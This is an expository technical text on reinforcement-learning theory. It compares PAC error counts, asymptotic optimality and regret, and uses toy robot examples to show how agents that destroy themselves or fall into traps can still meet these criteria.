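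So adding an action that is never worth taking can turn the hardest class, as measured by the best bound, into one of the easiest. MERL comes within logarithmic factors of the lower bound on the worst class of N environments, but when a switch is added to that class, it is worse than the best policy by a factor of millions. We would not want it to close that gap. Lattimore and colleagues do not blame MERL for such a gap, since jumping into a trap without rewards is "clearly sub-optimal by any realistic measure".

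### Where the criticism comes from

Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, describes the problem as a well-known flaw and cites Kakade's thesis. Majeed explains that a learner's guarantee concerns the histories that the learner itself is likely to produce. An agent that knew the optimal policy from the start might produce quite different histories, and the learner might lose a great deal by never reaching them. Majeed's example is an agent that jumps into a trap and then acts optimally, given that it is trapped.

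Kakade's own wording is milder. Kakade calls the criterion "somewhat self-referential" and writes that counting exploration steps is "a rather different question than maximizing the total reward" over the agent's life. Kakade defends the change of question by arguing that an agent without prior knowledge cannot reasonably be expected to find the best policy for a whole life from the experience of that same life. The passages that introduce the criterion mention neither traps nor self-destruction. The example of an agent that benefits from the self-reference came later, from Lattimore and colleagues in 2013 and Sunehag and Hutter in 2015.

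The criticism of error counts also applies to weak asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's average shortfall to approach zero in the long run. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent can achieve this by navigating into traps, where the optimal policy is simple and the rewards may be very low. The two criteria are closely related. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike (2016) describes another form of asymptotic optimality as essentially a weaker PAC guarantee without a rate of convergence.

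### Algorithms that press the switch

The published algorithms do not try to minimise their error count, so they would not destroy themselves to improve it. R-MAX follows the policy with the highest value in its optimistic model. MERL only follows policies that are optimal for some environment still on its list, so it would not press a switch that is fatal in all of them.

The situation changes when the agent does not know what the switch does. Kakade's version of R-MAX uses balanced wandering: in a state it does not yet know well, the agent picks the action it has tried least often there, breaking ties at random. In a workplace where the only two actions are paid work and pressing an unlabelled switch that destroys the agent, it presses the switch at the first or second step. By then it has earned at most 1 and made at most two errors, and it will never make another. An algorithm with a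 proven polynomial bound thus behaves almost exactly like the agent in the example, though it presses the switch because it is exploring.

MERL can do the same. Suppose its list contains two environments in which work earns 0.5 per step. In one, pressing the switch leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, and in the other it destroys the robot. The value of working is the same in both environments, but the value of pressing the switch differs by almost 100. MERL tests the policy whose value differs most between its candidate environments, so it presses the switch at the first step. If the switch destroys the robot, MERL makes one error and earns nothing.

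In these cases the low error count is an unintended side effect. But someone who compares algorithms only by their error counts will see the destroyed robot as a quick learner. Sunehag and Hutter's warning is therefore aimed mainly at people who choose between algorithms, since they are the ones who might optimise the bound for its own sake.

### How many errors destruction costs

A defender of the criterion could point out that it does register the fatal step. The robot that presses the switch at once makes one error, and one that has been heading for the switch for a long time makes 230. However, this number has a ceiling. A robot that is k steps away from destroying itself can fall short by at most γᵏ/(1−γ), which exceeds ε only if k is less than about

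1/(1−γ) · ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this expression equals 230. It is the same as the horizon H in the R-MAX proof, and it does not depend on how long the robot would otherwise have operated. A robot that destroys itself may lose a million steps of paid work, but its destruction adds at most 230 to the count, a small fraction of a bound in the millions.

A smaller ε does not help, as the error counts for the same three robots show:

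| ε | Presses the switch at step 1 | Earns nothing for 500 steps, then 1 per step | Presses the switch at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 490 | 230 |
| 1 | 1 | 499 | 459 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 500 | 688 |

A smaller ε also counts steps with small shortfalls as errors. The robot that presses the switch immediately has no such steps, so its error count stays at 1 for every ε below 100. With ε = 0.1, the robot that works perfectly for 9,999 steps has more errors than the slow learner.

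Destruction may also add nothing at all to the count. Suppose a robot does the paid work but needlessly steps over a live cable each time, and the cable destroys it with a probability of 1 in 1,000. At each step it survives with probability 0.999, earns 1 and continues. Its value V therefore satisfies

V = 0.999 · (1 + 0.99 · V)

which gives V = 90.9. The robot is 9.1 below the optimal value of 100, within the tolerance of 10. It makes no errors while it is intact and none after it has been destroyed. Yet it earns only 999 on average over its whole life, and its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000.

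Here a smaller ε does matter, because with ε = 1 every step over the cable is an error. But the criterion still allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, because a danger that is unlikely to occur within the effective horizon hardly affects the value. In general, the allowed risk is roughly ε(1−γ)² per step, so a designer who wants the robot to survive for a very long time has to choose ε with that lifetime in mind.

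### How to model death

All these calculations assume that a destroyed robot continues to receive rewards of 0. This may seem artificial, since a real robot would receive nothing after being destroyed. One might prefer to say that the interaction ends there, with no further steps to count.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares the two ways of modelling death. It studies AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment. AIXI's environment models may assign the possible next observations and rewards a total probability of less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies at that step. After death, the environment returns nothing and the agent stops acting. In the cable example, the probabilities would add up to 0.999, and the missing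 0.001 would be the risk from the cable. Leike and Hutter also mention this interpretation, but they regard the missing probability mainly as a technical device that their argument does not depend on.

The alternative is a death state, in which the agent receives the same observation and reward forever. Martin and colleagues convert the first model into the second by adding a special observation that signals death, giving it the missing probability and attaching a reward of 0 to it. They prove that every policy then has the same value in both models, because the value is a sum of rewards and adding zeros does not change it.

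The error count is also the same in both models. Before death, the agent's value and the optimal value are unchanged, so the same steps are errors. After death, neither model adds errors, because one has infinitely many steps without errors and the other has no steps. The robot that immediately presses the switch therefore makes one error in both models. To count the steps after its destruction as errors, we would have to compare it with a robot that had not pressed the switch, and so stop making the comparison from the agent's own history.

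Penalizing destruction doesn't help either. Suppose we allow negative rewards and a destroyed robot receives −1,000 at every step. Every policy has the same value after the destruction, so the robot still makes no errors from then on. The robot that presses the switch at the first step now falls short by 100,100 instead of 100, but this still counts as one error. Of the three robots, only the one that presses the switch at step 10,000 makes more errors, 917 instead of 230, because its value begins to fall earlier.

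The range of rewards matters more when death ends the interaction. Normally we can add a constant to all rewards without changing which policy is best. Suppose the paid task earns 0.5 per step and we subtract 1 from every reward, so paid work earns −0.5 and unpaid work −1. In the model with a death state, the destroyed robot's reward also falls, from 0 to −1, and all differences between policies stay the same. If the interaction simply ends, there is no reward to subtract from, and death keeps its value of 0. Working forever now has a value of −50, so pressing the switch is the best policy. A robot that presses it makes no errors, while one that works forever makes an error at every step. Martin and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that knows its environment will choose certain death whenever it can if all rewards are negative. If rewards are non-negative and some other action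 still has a positive value, it will avoid certain death. With rewards between 0 and 1, as used here, death is at least as bad as any other outcome.

An agent cannot easily learn about death in either model. Majeed points out that an agent in the usual framework is effectively eternal. If someone switches it off and later on again, it can notice a gap in its experience, but its history never contains a permanent end. A designer could teach the agent to avoid danger by sending it a very low reward after a dangerous episode, but Majeed warns that this may be expensive. Martin and colleagues find a related effect in AIXI. Like a robot that has stepped over the cable 500 times, AIXI has only ever observed its own survival. The longer it survives, the lower it estimates the probability of dying on its current course, and in the limit this estimate goes to 0 whatever the true probability is.

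### True and uninformative bounds

None of this refutes a sample complexity theorem. An agent that destroys itself meets the definition, and the proof for R-MAX also holds in MDPs with traps. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, on all but Λ steps,

V(π, hₜ) ≥ V*(hₜ) − ε

This inequality holds whether or not the robot is intact, but it is more informative when V*(hₜ) is higher. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, it guarantees a value of at least 90 for an intact robot. For a destroyed robot, it guarantees only a value of at least −10, which we already knew because rewards are never negative.

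Under a finite bound, however, there is only a small probability that the robot stays intact but works on the wrong tasks forever, because it would then make infinitely many errors. On all but a limited number of steps, either the robot has a value of at least 90, or the best value it can still achieve has fallen below 100. Sunehag and Hutter therefore regard such bounds as evidence that an agent learns well from its experience, but deny that they directly guarantee good performance.

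To rule out the second possibility, we need to know something about the environment, for example that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. A sharper analysis of the algorithm would not be enough because, as Sunehag and Hutter stress, no agent can be sure of a good outcome in fully general environments.

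## Asymptotic optimality and what it shares with error counts

A finite sample complexity bound limits how many errors an agent makes. Asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent's value approach the optimal value as the run goes on. The shortfall at step t is

Δₜ = V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ)

where hₜ is again the history that the policy π itself has produced. An asymptotically optimal policy has Δₜ → 0 in every environment of the class. Because chance affects the shortfall, the arrow can mean several things, and Leike distinguishes four versions.

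| Version | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (almost sure) | P(Δₜ → 0) = 1 | In almost every run, the shortfall eventually stays below any tolerance |
| In mean | E[Δₜ] → 0 | The shortfall at step t, averaged over all possible runs, goes to 0 |
| In probability | P(Δₜ > ε) → 0 for every ε > 0 | The probability that step t is an error goes to 0 |
| Weak (average over time) | P((Δ₁ + … + Δₜ)/t → 0) = 1 | In almost every run, the average shortfall so far goes to 0 |

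Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced the strong and weak versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*.

### Which versions imply which

Strong asymptotic optimality implies the other three. Convergence in mean and convergence in probability are equivalent because no shortfall exceeds 1/(1−γ). Large shortfalls therefore contribute little to the mean once they become rare, and they must be rare if the mean is close to 0.

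No other implication holds. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.99 has a task that gives a reward of 1 per step, but it idles at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a pattern Leike uses in a similar example. At each of these steps it falls short by at least 1, so the shortfall does not converge to zero, and since nothing here is random, it does not converge to zero in mean either. But the idle steps become so sparse that the average shortfall over the first million steps is at most 0.002. The robot is therefore only weakly asymptotically optimal.

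Suppose the robot now divides its life into blocks, with block n running from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. At the start of block n, it decides with probability 1/n to idle through the whole block. The probability of idling at a late step is small, so the robot converges in mean. But with probability 1 it idles through infinitely many blocks, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. At the end of each such block, it has spent half its life with a shortfall near 100, so its average shortfall is around 50 or more. It is therefore not weakly asymptotically optimal.

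Random breaks also distinguish strong asymptotic optimality from the other versions. Suppose the robot starts a break at step t with probability 1/t. If each break lasts one step, the robot takes infinitely many breaks but is still strongly asymptotically optimal, because its value averages over the random choice it is about to make and so falls short by at most 100/t. If each break lasts two steps, the robot is already committed to the break at the second step, and its value then falls short by at least 1. This happens infinitely often, so the shortfall converges to zero in mean but not almost surely.

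### From error counts to convergence

Write L(ε) for the error count at tolerance ε. A policy with a finite sample complexity for every ε and δ is strongly asymptotically optimal, and the proof is short. Let Λ(ε, δ) be the bound. In any environment of the class,

P(L(ε) = ∞) ≤ P(L(ε) > Λ(ε, δ)) < δ

The left side does not depend on δ, and δ can be as small as we like, so the left side is 0. This holds for ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so each of these tolerances fails with probability 0. Countably many events of probability 0 together still have probability 0. So in almost every run, for each of these tolerances, the shortfall eventually stays within it, which means the shortfall converges to 0.

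In a finite class the reverse also holds. If the shortfall converges almost surely, L(ε) is finite in almost every run, so in each environment some number Λ satisfies P(L(ε) > Λ) < δ. The largest of these numbers works for the whole class. We can't tell from convergence alone how large it is, because the shortfall converges even for a robot that idles for its first billion steps and then works perfectly.

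In an infinite class, there may be no largest number of errors. In the example of the workshop that starts to pay at an unknown step k or never, no deterministic robot has a finite bound. Suppose that at step t a robot in the office walks to the workshop with probability 1/√t, and that in the workshop it tries the work with probability 1/√t and otherwise walks back. Once it finds that the work pays, it stays. In the building where the workshop never pays, the robot's shortfall is below 100/√t and goes to 0. In the other buildings, it tries the work at a rate of about 1/t per step, which is enough for infinitely many attempts, so it eventually finds the reward and acts optimally from then on. The robot is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal. But if the workshop starts to pay at step one million, the robot has about an even chance of not noticing for another million steps, all of them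 errors. The number of errors grows with k, so no single Λ bounds it for every building.

### Algorithms tuned to one tolerance

The proof above requires a single policy that meets the bounds for all ε and δ. R-MAX takes ε and δ as inputs, so each choice gives a different policy, and none of them is guaranteed to converge. Suppose wages are random, with an average of 0.5 in the office and 0.51 in the workshop. R-MAX stops updating its estimates after m trials of each action, and by bad luck its final estimates may be higher for the office. The robot then stays in the office forever with a value of 50, although moving to the workshop would give it 0.99 · 51 = 50.49. If ε = 1, this shortfall of 0.49 never counts as an error.

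Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, point out that an algorithm can meet its bound and still be suboptimal by ε/2 in every episode. They add that algorithms such as MoRmax and Delayed Q-learning must be given ε in advance and eventually stop improving. Letting them keep learning would not help, because their confidence intervals are valid only for a limited number of episodes.

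Dann and colleagues' remedy is a stronger guarantee, Uniform-PAC. With probability at least 1−δ, the error counts for all ε > 0 must simultaneously stay below a polynomial in 1/ε and the other parameters. An algorithm with this property converges to optimal behaviour with probability at least 1−δ, though not with probability 1, since δ is still fixed. They construct such an algorithm, UBEV, for tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps. UBEV takes no ε as input and updates its policy after every episode, using confidence intervals that remain valid however long it runs.

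Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, reach probability 1 by shrinking both ε and δ. In a reachability task the agent tries to reach a target state, and a policy's value is its probability of ever getting there. No algorithm has a PAC guarantee for such tasks without further knowledge of the MDP. To see why, imagine a jammed door that opens with probability p at each push. A robot that keeps pushing will eventually get through if p is positive, however small, but never if p is 0. No number of failed pushes can tell us whether p is 0 or just very small. But if we know that p is either 0 or at least 0.01, then 459 failed pushes are enough to conclude with 99 per cent confidence that the door will stay shut.

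The algorithm therefore guesses. In stage k it assumes that every non-zero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and it also sets ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. The proof then has three steps:

1. From some stage on, the guess is correct. With enough simulated runs, the policy from stage k is then within 1/2ᵏ of the optimum with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
2. The algorithm considers only deterministic policies without memory, of which a finite MDP has finitely many. There is thus a smallest gap between the optimal value and the next best. Once ε is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy has to be exactly optimal.
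3. The failure probabilities 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, only finitely many stages then fail, with probability 1.

So every policy after some stage is optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the gap, from which that stage can in principle be calculated. For 4 states, 2 actions and transition probabilities of 0, 1/2 or 1, the bound is 2⁻⁴⁰, so the proof guarantees optimal policies only from stage 40. On nine standard benchmarks, the learned policies' quality settled at a median of stage 2.

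This result depends on a simulator that the algorithm can reset. The algorithm outputs policies, and Palasamudram and colleagues judge each one from the task's initial state. A policy that makes a simulated robot fall down a shaft therefore gets no credit for behaving optimally at the bottom.

### Why a deterministic agent cannot converge everywhere

Convergence is harder without resets and with a much larger class of environments. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, at least for computable discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

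Their proof uses an environment with two actions, "up", which gives a reward of 0.5, and "down", which gives 0. With γ = 0.99, the optimal value is 50. If an agent plays down 28 times in a row, its value at the start of that stretch is at most 0.99²⁸ · 50 = 37.7. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so there is a step T after which it never does it again. A second environment is identical except that, after step T, 28 downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further down. The agent never unlocks this reward, so its observations and actions are the same as in the first environment, and its value is at most 50. Playing down forever would have a value of 0.99²⁸ · 100 = 75.5, so the agent falls short of the optimal value by at least 25 at every step from T on.

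If the agent explores infinitely often, it loses a fixed amount each time, but if it stops exploring, it can't detect later changes. Lattimore and Hutter show that no computable deterministic policy achieves even weak asymptotic optimality, because a computable environment could run the agent's program and reward only the action the agent is not going to take. With geometric discounting, incomputable agents that explore in increasingly rare bursts do achieve it. With some other forms of discounting, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, so it has to spend a constant share of its life exploring, and no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.

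Randomness avoids this problem, as it did for the robot with one-step breaks. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use it to construct Inq, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded. For every length m, Inq finds the m-step "expedition" from which it expects to learn the most about its environment. It takes the next step of that expedition with probability proportional to the expected information, capped at 1/(m²(m+1)). Inq decides again at every step whether to explore, because the value of an agent that committed to long expeditions would drop infinitely often. The prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is a finite amount to learn, and the probability of exploring goes to 0.

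The drawback is that Inq is slow. It chooses a ten-step expedition with probability at most 1 in 1,100, and it has to choose the expedition ten separate times to complete it, so the probability of completing it is at most about 1 in 10³⁰.

### Bayesian and optimistic agents

A Bayesian agent that maximises its expected value may not explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and his result applies to every Bayes-optimal policy over that class.

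Leike's proof is by contradiction. Staying put yields a reward of 0.5 per step, and exploring leads into a corridor with no reward, so long that entering it has almost no value. Suppose a Bayesian agent enters the corridor infinitely often. It learns to predict the value of its own policy, so it would eventually enter while expecting almost nothing. But the probability it assigns to the true environment never falls below the prior w, so it expects at least 50w from staying put. It would therefore stay put, which contradicts the assumption, so it must stop exploring at some point. If exploring starts to yield a reward of 1 per step after that, the agent has a shortfall of 50 forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

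An example in Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, shows how soon this can happen. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until an unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0 and spreads the rest over possible starting steps, with 1/4 on the first. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 5.875 if the agent tries the second action at once and 5 if it never tries it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. The expected discounted reward from trying it again is then at most 4.55, so the agent stops trying. If the action starts to give 1 at step 200, the agent gets half the reward it could have from then on.

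Thompson sampling explores more. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows that environment's optimal policy for about one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike and three co-authors proved that it converges in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment. Roughly, if the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it receives less than predicted and learns from the difference. If it draws one that predicts too little, it may learn nothing, but it keeps drawing better ones, and the rewards from following their policies rule out the pessimistic candidates. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) defines a quantity that measures how far the agent is from knowing what each candidate's optimal policy would earn. Under some technical conditions, an agent converges in mean exactly when this quantity goes to 0.

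Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In the building where the workshop never gives a reward, the robot occasionally draws an environment in which the workshop has just begun to give one. The robot walks over and is then committed to trying the work. At that point, the best policy is to turn back, which is worth 49.5, while the robot's own policy is worth at most 49.005. This shortfall of about 0.5 recurs forever, but less and less often. Cohen and colleagues later described Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike's paper explicitly leaves that question open, and convergence in mean does not imply weak asymptotic optimality.

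For smaller classes of environments, optimism is enough. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that starts with a finite list of deterministic environments and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. When an observation contradicts that environment, the agent removes it from the list and switches to the most favourable of the rest. Because the list is finite, this can happen only finitely many times. After the last contradiction, the agent achieves the value predicted by its chosen environment, which is at least the true optimal value, so it is exactly optimal from then on.

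The same reasoning gives an error count. The agent can fall short by more than ε only if a contradiction is less than a horizon away, so with N environments it makes at most

N/(1−γ) · ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))

errors. For N = 10, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is about 4,600. The agent does not use ε, so one policy meets the bound for every ε, as the step from counts to convergence requires.

In random environments, there may be no single observation that rules out a candidate. Sunehag and Hutter's agent therefore drops a candidate when the probability that candidate assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest such probability. The agent may drop the true environment by bad luck, so they guarantee convergence only with probability at least 1 − z(N−1) for N environments, which is 99.1 per cent when N = 10 and z = 0.001. They extend the result to compact classes under further technical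 conditions, again with high probability.

### Convergence in a trap

The robot that destroys itself at the first step is strongly asymptotically optimal. Like the error count, the limit is calculated along the robot's own history, where the shortfall is 0 from the second step on. The robot therefore satisfies all four versions of asymptotic optimality in every environment where the switch is fatal. Lattimore and Hutter noted in 2011 that an agent counts as optimal even if it deliberately enters a "hell" from which it cannot escape. They added that PAC algorithms for MDPs have the same problem, and thought it unavoidable when an agent learns in environments with traps.

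In one respect asymptotic optimality is even more lenient than an error count. The robot that idles for its first billion steps makes about a billion errors, but they don't affect the limit, because no finite stretch of behaviour does. This fits badly with discounting. For γ = 0.99, all rewards after the first 1,000 steps carry 0.004 per cent of the weight in the agent's value at step 1. Asymptotic optimality thus places no restriction on the agent's behaviour during the steps that carry nearly all the weight. Leike also sees a tension between a guarantee about the distant future and a discount factor that favours the present.

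### Why exploring everything is fatal

Cohen and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that, under one assumption, an agent that is asymptotically optimal over all computable environments will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

The theorem concerns events in general, where an event is any set of infinite histories, such as those in which the agent gets destroyed. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps encountering some recognisable situation from which it could cause the event. More precisely, there must be a computable plan, a number of steps and a probability p > 0 such that, whenever the situation occurs, following the plan for that many steps would cause the event with probability greater than p. Otherwise the event "becomes inaccessible".

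The assumption, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1/(1−γ). The environment may still pay a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as it does not pay nearly 1 at nearly every step over the agent's horizon. Cohen and colleagues then prove:

- If the true environment satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then for every event, with probability 1, the event happens or becomes inaccessible.
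- If the agent is only weakly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 the event happens or is no longer regularly accessible. In other words, no situation from which the agent could reliably bring it about makes up a lasting share of all steps.

Applied to destruction, this means that the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. The word would be odd for a chess program, which never had that ability, but a machine acting in the real world would have to lose a great many other abilities before it could no longer destroy itself, since a person can do so with even a pen.

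The proof uses a lemma that such an agent must try everything. Suppose a robot regularly passes a live cable, and each touch has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying it. The robot has touched the cable seven times and never does so again. Some computable environment is identical to the true one except that an eighth touch brings a reward of 1 at every step forever. The robot never finds out which environment it is in, so it behaves the same way in both. In the environment with the hidden reward, the optimal value is about 100 whenever the robot stands next to the cable. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value stays below 100 by some fixed margin. Its shortfall therefore does not converge to zero, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal.

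The robot therefore has to touch the cable an eighth time, and the same argument applies to every later touch while the robot is intact and the cable is within reach. The robot's chance of surviving is 37 per cent after 100 touches and 0.004 per cent after 1,000, and it approaches 0 as the touches continue. The argument also covers plans of many steps, so requiring a complicated sequence of actions to reach the danger only delays the robot's destruction.

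The No Heaven assumption matters because a robot that already earns almost the maximum reward has little to gain from exploring and could stop. Cohen and colleagues state that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq and Thompson sampling, try everything even when the assumption fails.

The theorem depends just as much on the size of the class. Its proof requires an environment where a reward appears only after the eighth touch, another where it appears only after the ninth, and so on forever. If the designer can rule these out, an asymptotically optimal agent can leave the cable alone. Agents with finite error bounds work in classes without such an infinite series, so the theorem does not apply to R-MAX in MDPs of a fixed size or to MERL with its finite list. R-MAX may still touch the cable while it collects its m samples. Cohen and colleagues chose the larger class because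 the real world is not a small MDP whose states an agent can observe and revisit.

In this light, the Bayesian agent that stops exploring looks less like a failure. Cohen and colleagues call its behaviour reasonable, and they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. One of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out. The child thought flight unlikely and the test too dangerous, but was troubled that the question would stay open and that never flying might be an enormous loss.

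## Regret against the best policy from the start

Error counts and asymptotic optimality both compare an agent with the best it can still achieve. Regret compares it with the best policy followed from the first step, so bad early decisions stay in the comparison however long the run lasts. Leike defines the regret of a policy π in an environment μ after m steps as

R(m) = max over all policies π′ of E[r₁ + … + rₘ under π′] − E[r₁ + … + rₘ under π]

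The rewards are undiscounted, and regret is never negative. The policy π′ may depend on μ and m. In the rich building, for example, the best policy is to work in the office when m = 1 and to walk to the workshop when m = 100.

In the poor building, a robot that tests the workshop earns 0.2 in three steps, while office work would have earned 1.5. Its regret is 1.3 after the third step and stays there. In the rich building, a robot that never leaves the office has a regret of 0.5m − 1, which is 499 after 1,000 steps. This regret is linear because the robot keeps losing 0.5 per step. If regret is sublinear, R(m)/m goes to 0 and the agent's average reward approaches that of the best policy. Leike calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm is guaranteed sublinear regret in it.

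A robot that destroys itself has linear regret, because the benchmark policy keeps earning after the robot has stopped. For the three robots of the self-destruct example, regret gives a very different ranking from the error count (with γ = 0.99 and ε = 10):

| Robot | Errors | Regret after 10,000 steps | Regret after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the switch at step 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
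| Earns nothing for 500 steps, then 1 per step | 490 | 500 | 500 |
| Earns 1 per step, presses the switch at step 10,000 | 230 | 1 | 990,001 |

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that even a policy with the optimal discounted value can have linear regret, because regret ignores discounting. Suppose a robot has to choose between two corridors and cannot come back. One leads to a job that gives a reward of 0.5 per step from the start. The other gives nothing for 100 steps and 1 per step after that. With γ = 0.99, the corridors have discounted values of 50 and 36.6, so the robot takes the first. It makes no errors at any ε, but its regret is 4,900 after 10,000 steps and grows by 0.5 with each further step.

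### Heaven and hell

Regret includes the reward an agent loses by falling into a trap, but no agent can keep regret low in every environment. The standard proof is an example from Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), which Leike restates. An agent must choose between two doors. One leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to hell, where the reward is always 0. In environment A the left door leads to hell, and in environment B the right door does. The agent has no way to know which environment it is in before choosing.

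| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left door | m | 0 |
| Take the right door | 0 | m |
| Take the left door with probability p | pm | (1 − p)m |
| Toss a fair coin | m/2 | m/2 |

The third row covers every possible policy. The history is empty before the first step, so a policy takes the left door with the same probability p in both environments, and nothing it does afterwards affects its reward. The two regrets always add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more. Every policy therefore has linear regret in at least one environment.

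The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the maximum regret of a policy as its regret in the worst environment of a class. In this class, the policy of tossing a fair coin has the lowest maximum regret, m/2. This is an average over runs, and the agent's regret in any single run is either 0 or m.

The agent cannot improve on this by learning faster or computing more, because it must make the only decision that matters before it has any evidence. A clue on one of the doors would help, but it would change the class of environments.

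By contrast, every policy has a sample complexity of at most 1 in this class and is strongly asymptotically optimal. But any measure that penalizes traps heavily has the same difficulty as regret. Suppose a measure assigns a penalty c to ending up in hell. Any policy's expected penalties in A and B then add up to at least c, so at least one of them is at least c/2.

We can get sublinear regret only by narrowing the class of environments. Leike and colleagues prove sublinear regret for environments in which the agent can recover from its mistakes, and there are well-known regret bounds for communicating MDPs.

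### Regret along the agent's own path

Many papers on discounted MDPs nevertheless prove regret bounds without any such assumption. They use the word for a different quantity. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, define the regret after T steps as

Σ [ V*(sₜ) − V(π, hₜ) ], summed over t = 1, …, T

where sₜ is the state that the agent itself has reached. This is the sum of the shortfalls from the earlier sections, and it has the same flaw as the error count. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) uses the same definition.

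In *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, Ji and Li (2023) replace V(π, hₜ) with the value the agent would get by following its current plan forever. They expect regret as He and colleagues define it to be smaller, because a learner's plans improve, but they know of no formal way to convert between the two. Ma and Lee's theorem for EUBRL bounds the same kind of regret as Ji and Li's, so it does not compare the agent with one that follows the best policy from the first step.

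Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, use the rewards that the agent actually receives. Their γ-regret is

Σ [ (1−γ)V*(sₜ) − rₜ ], summed over the first T steps

where (1−γ)V* is the optimal value expressed as a reward per step. It differs from 1−γ times the sum of the agent's actual discounted shortfalls by at most 1/(1−γ). The three robots show how far these quantities can be from regret in the original sense. The figures are for one million steps and γ = 0.99.

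| Robot | Regret from the start | Sum of shortfalls on own path | γ-regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the switch at step 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Earns nothing for 500 steps, then 1 per step | 500 | about 40,000 | 500 |
| Earns 1 per step, presses the switch at step 10,000 | 990,001 | about 10,000 | 1 |

Both robots that destroy themselves have a γ-regret of 1, because each loses only the reward for the step when it presses the switch.

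This is why the bounds in these papers can hold in all finite MDPs. Ma and Lee prove that EUBRL's regret is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors and constants, at most

√(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5 + S²A/(1−γ)²

With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and a billion steps, the bound is about 2 × 10⁸, an average shortfall of 0.2 per step. This sublinear bound also applies to heaven and hell, a three-state MDP, even though an agent that goes to hell has a regret from the start of a billion. The bound still holds because it measures the shortfall from the agent's current state. That shortfall is at most 100 at the first step and zero afterwards.

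Zhou, He and Gu (2020), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping*, present their result as the first polynomial regret bound that needs neither a simulator nor a strong assumption such as ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to every state. The heaven and hell example rules out an agent that does well in MDPs with traps, but a reader who has the original definition of regret in mind would take the paper's claim to mean that such an agent exists.

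He and colleagues remark that an agent may get stuck in bad states within its first few steps, and that a bound on either their regret or the error count then doesn't guarantee that it learns a good policy. They consider this a fundamental limitation of learning in discounted MDPs without restarts.

Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, show exactly what the sum along the agent's own path leaves out. They pick a step n and split the expected loss against the best policy from the start into three parts:

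- finite-time regret, the reward already lost before step n;
- state regret, the optimal value of the state that the best policy would have reached by step n, minus the optimal value of the state that the agent has reached;
- residual regret, the loss from continuing with the agent's own policy instead of switching to the optimal one at step n.

The shortfall at step n is the residual regret alone. At step 2, the robot that has pressed the switch has a finite-time regret of 1, a state regret of 100 and a residual regret of 0. The slow learner also has a finite-time regret of 1, but its state regret is 0 and its residual regret is 99.3.

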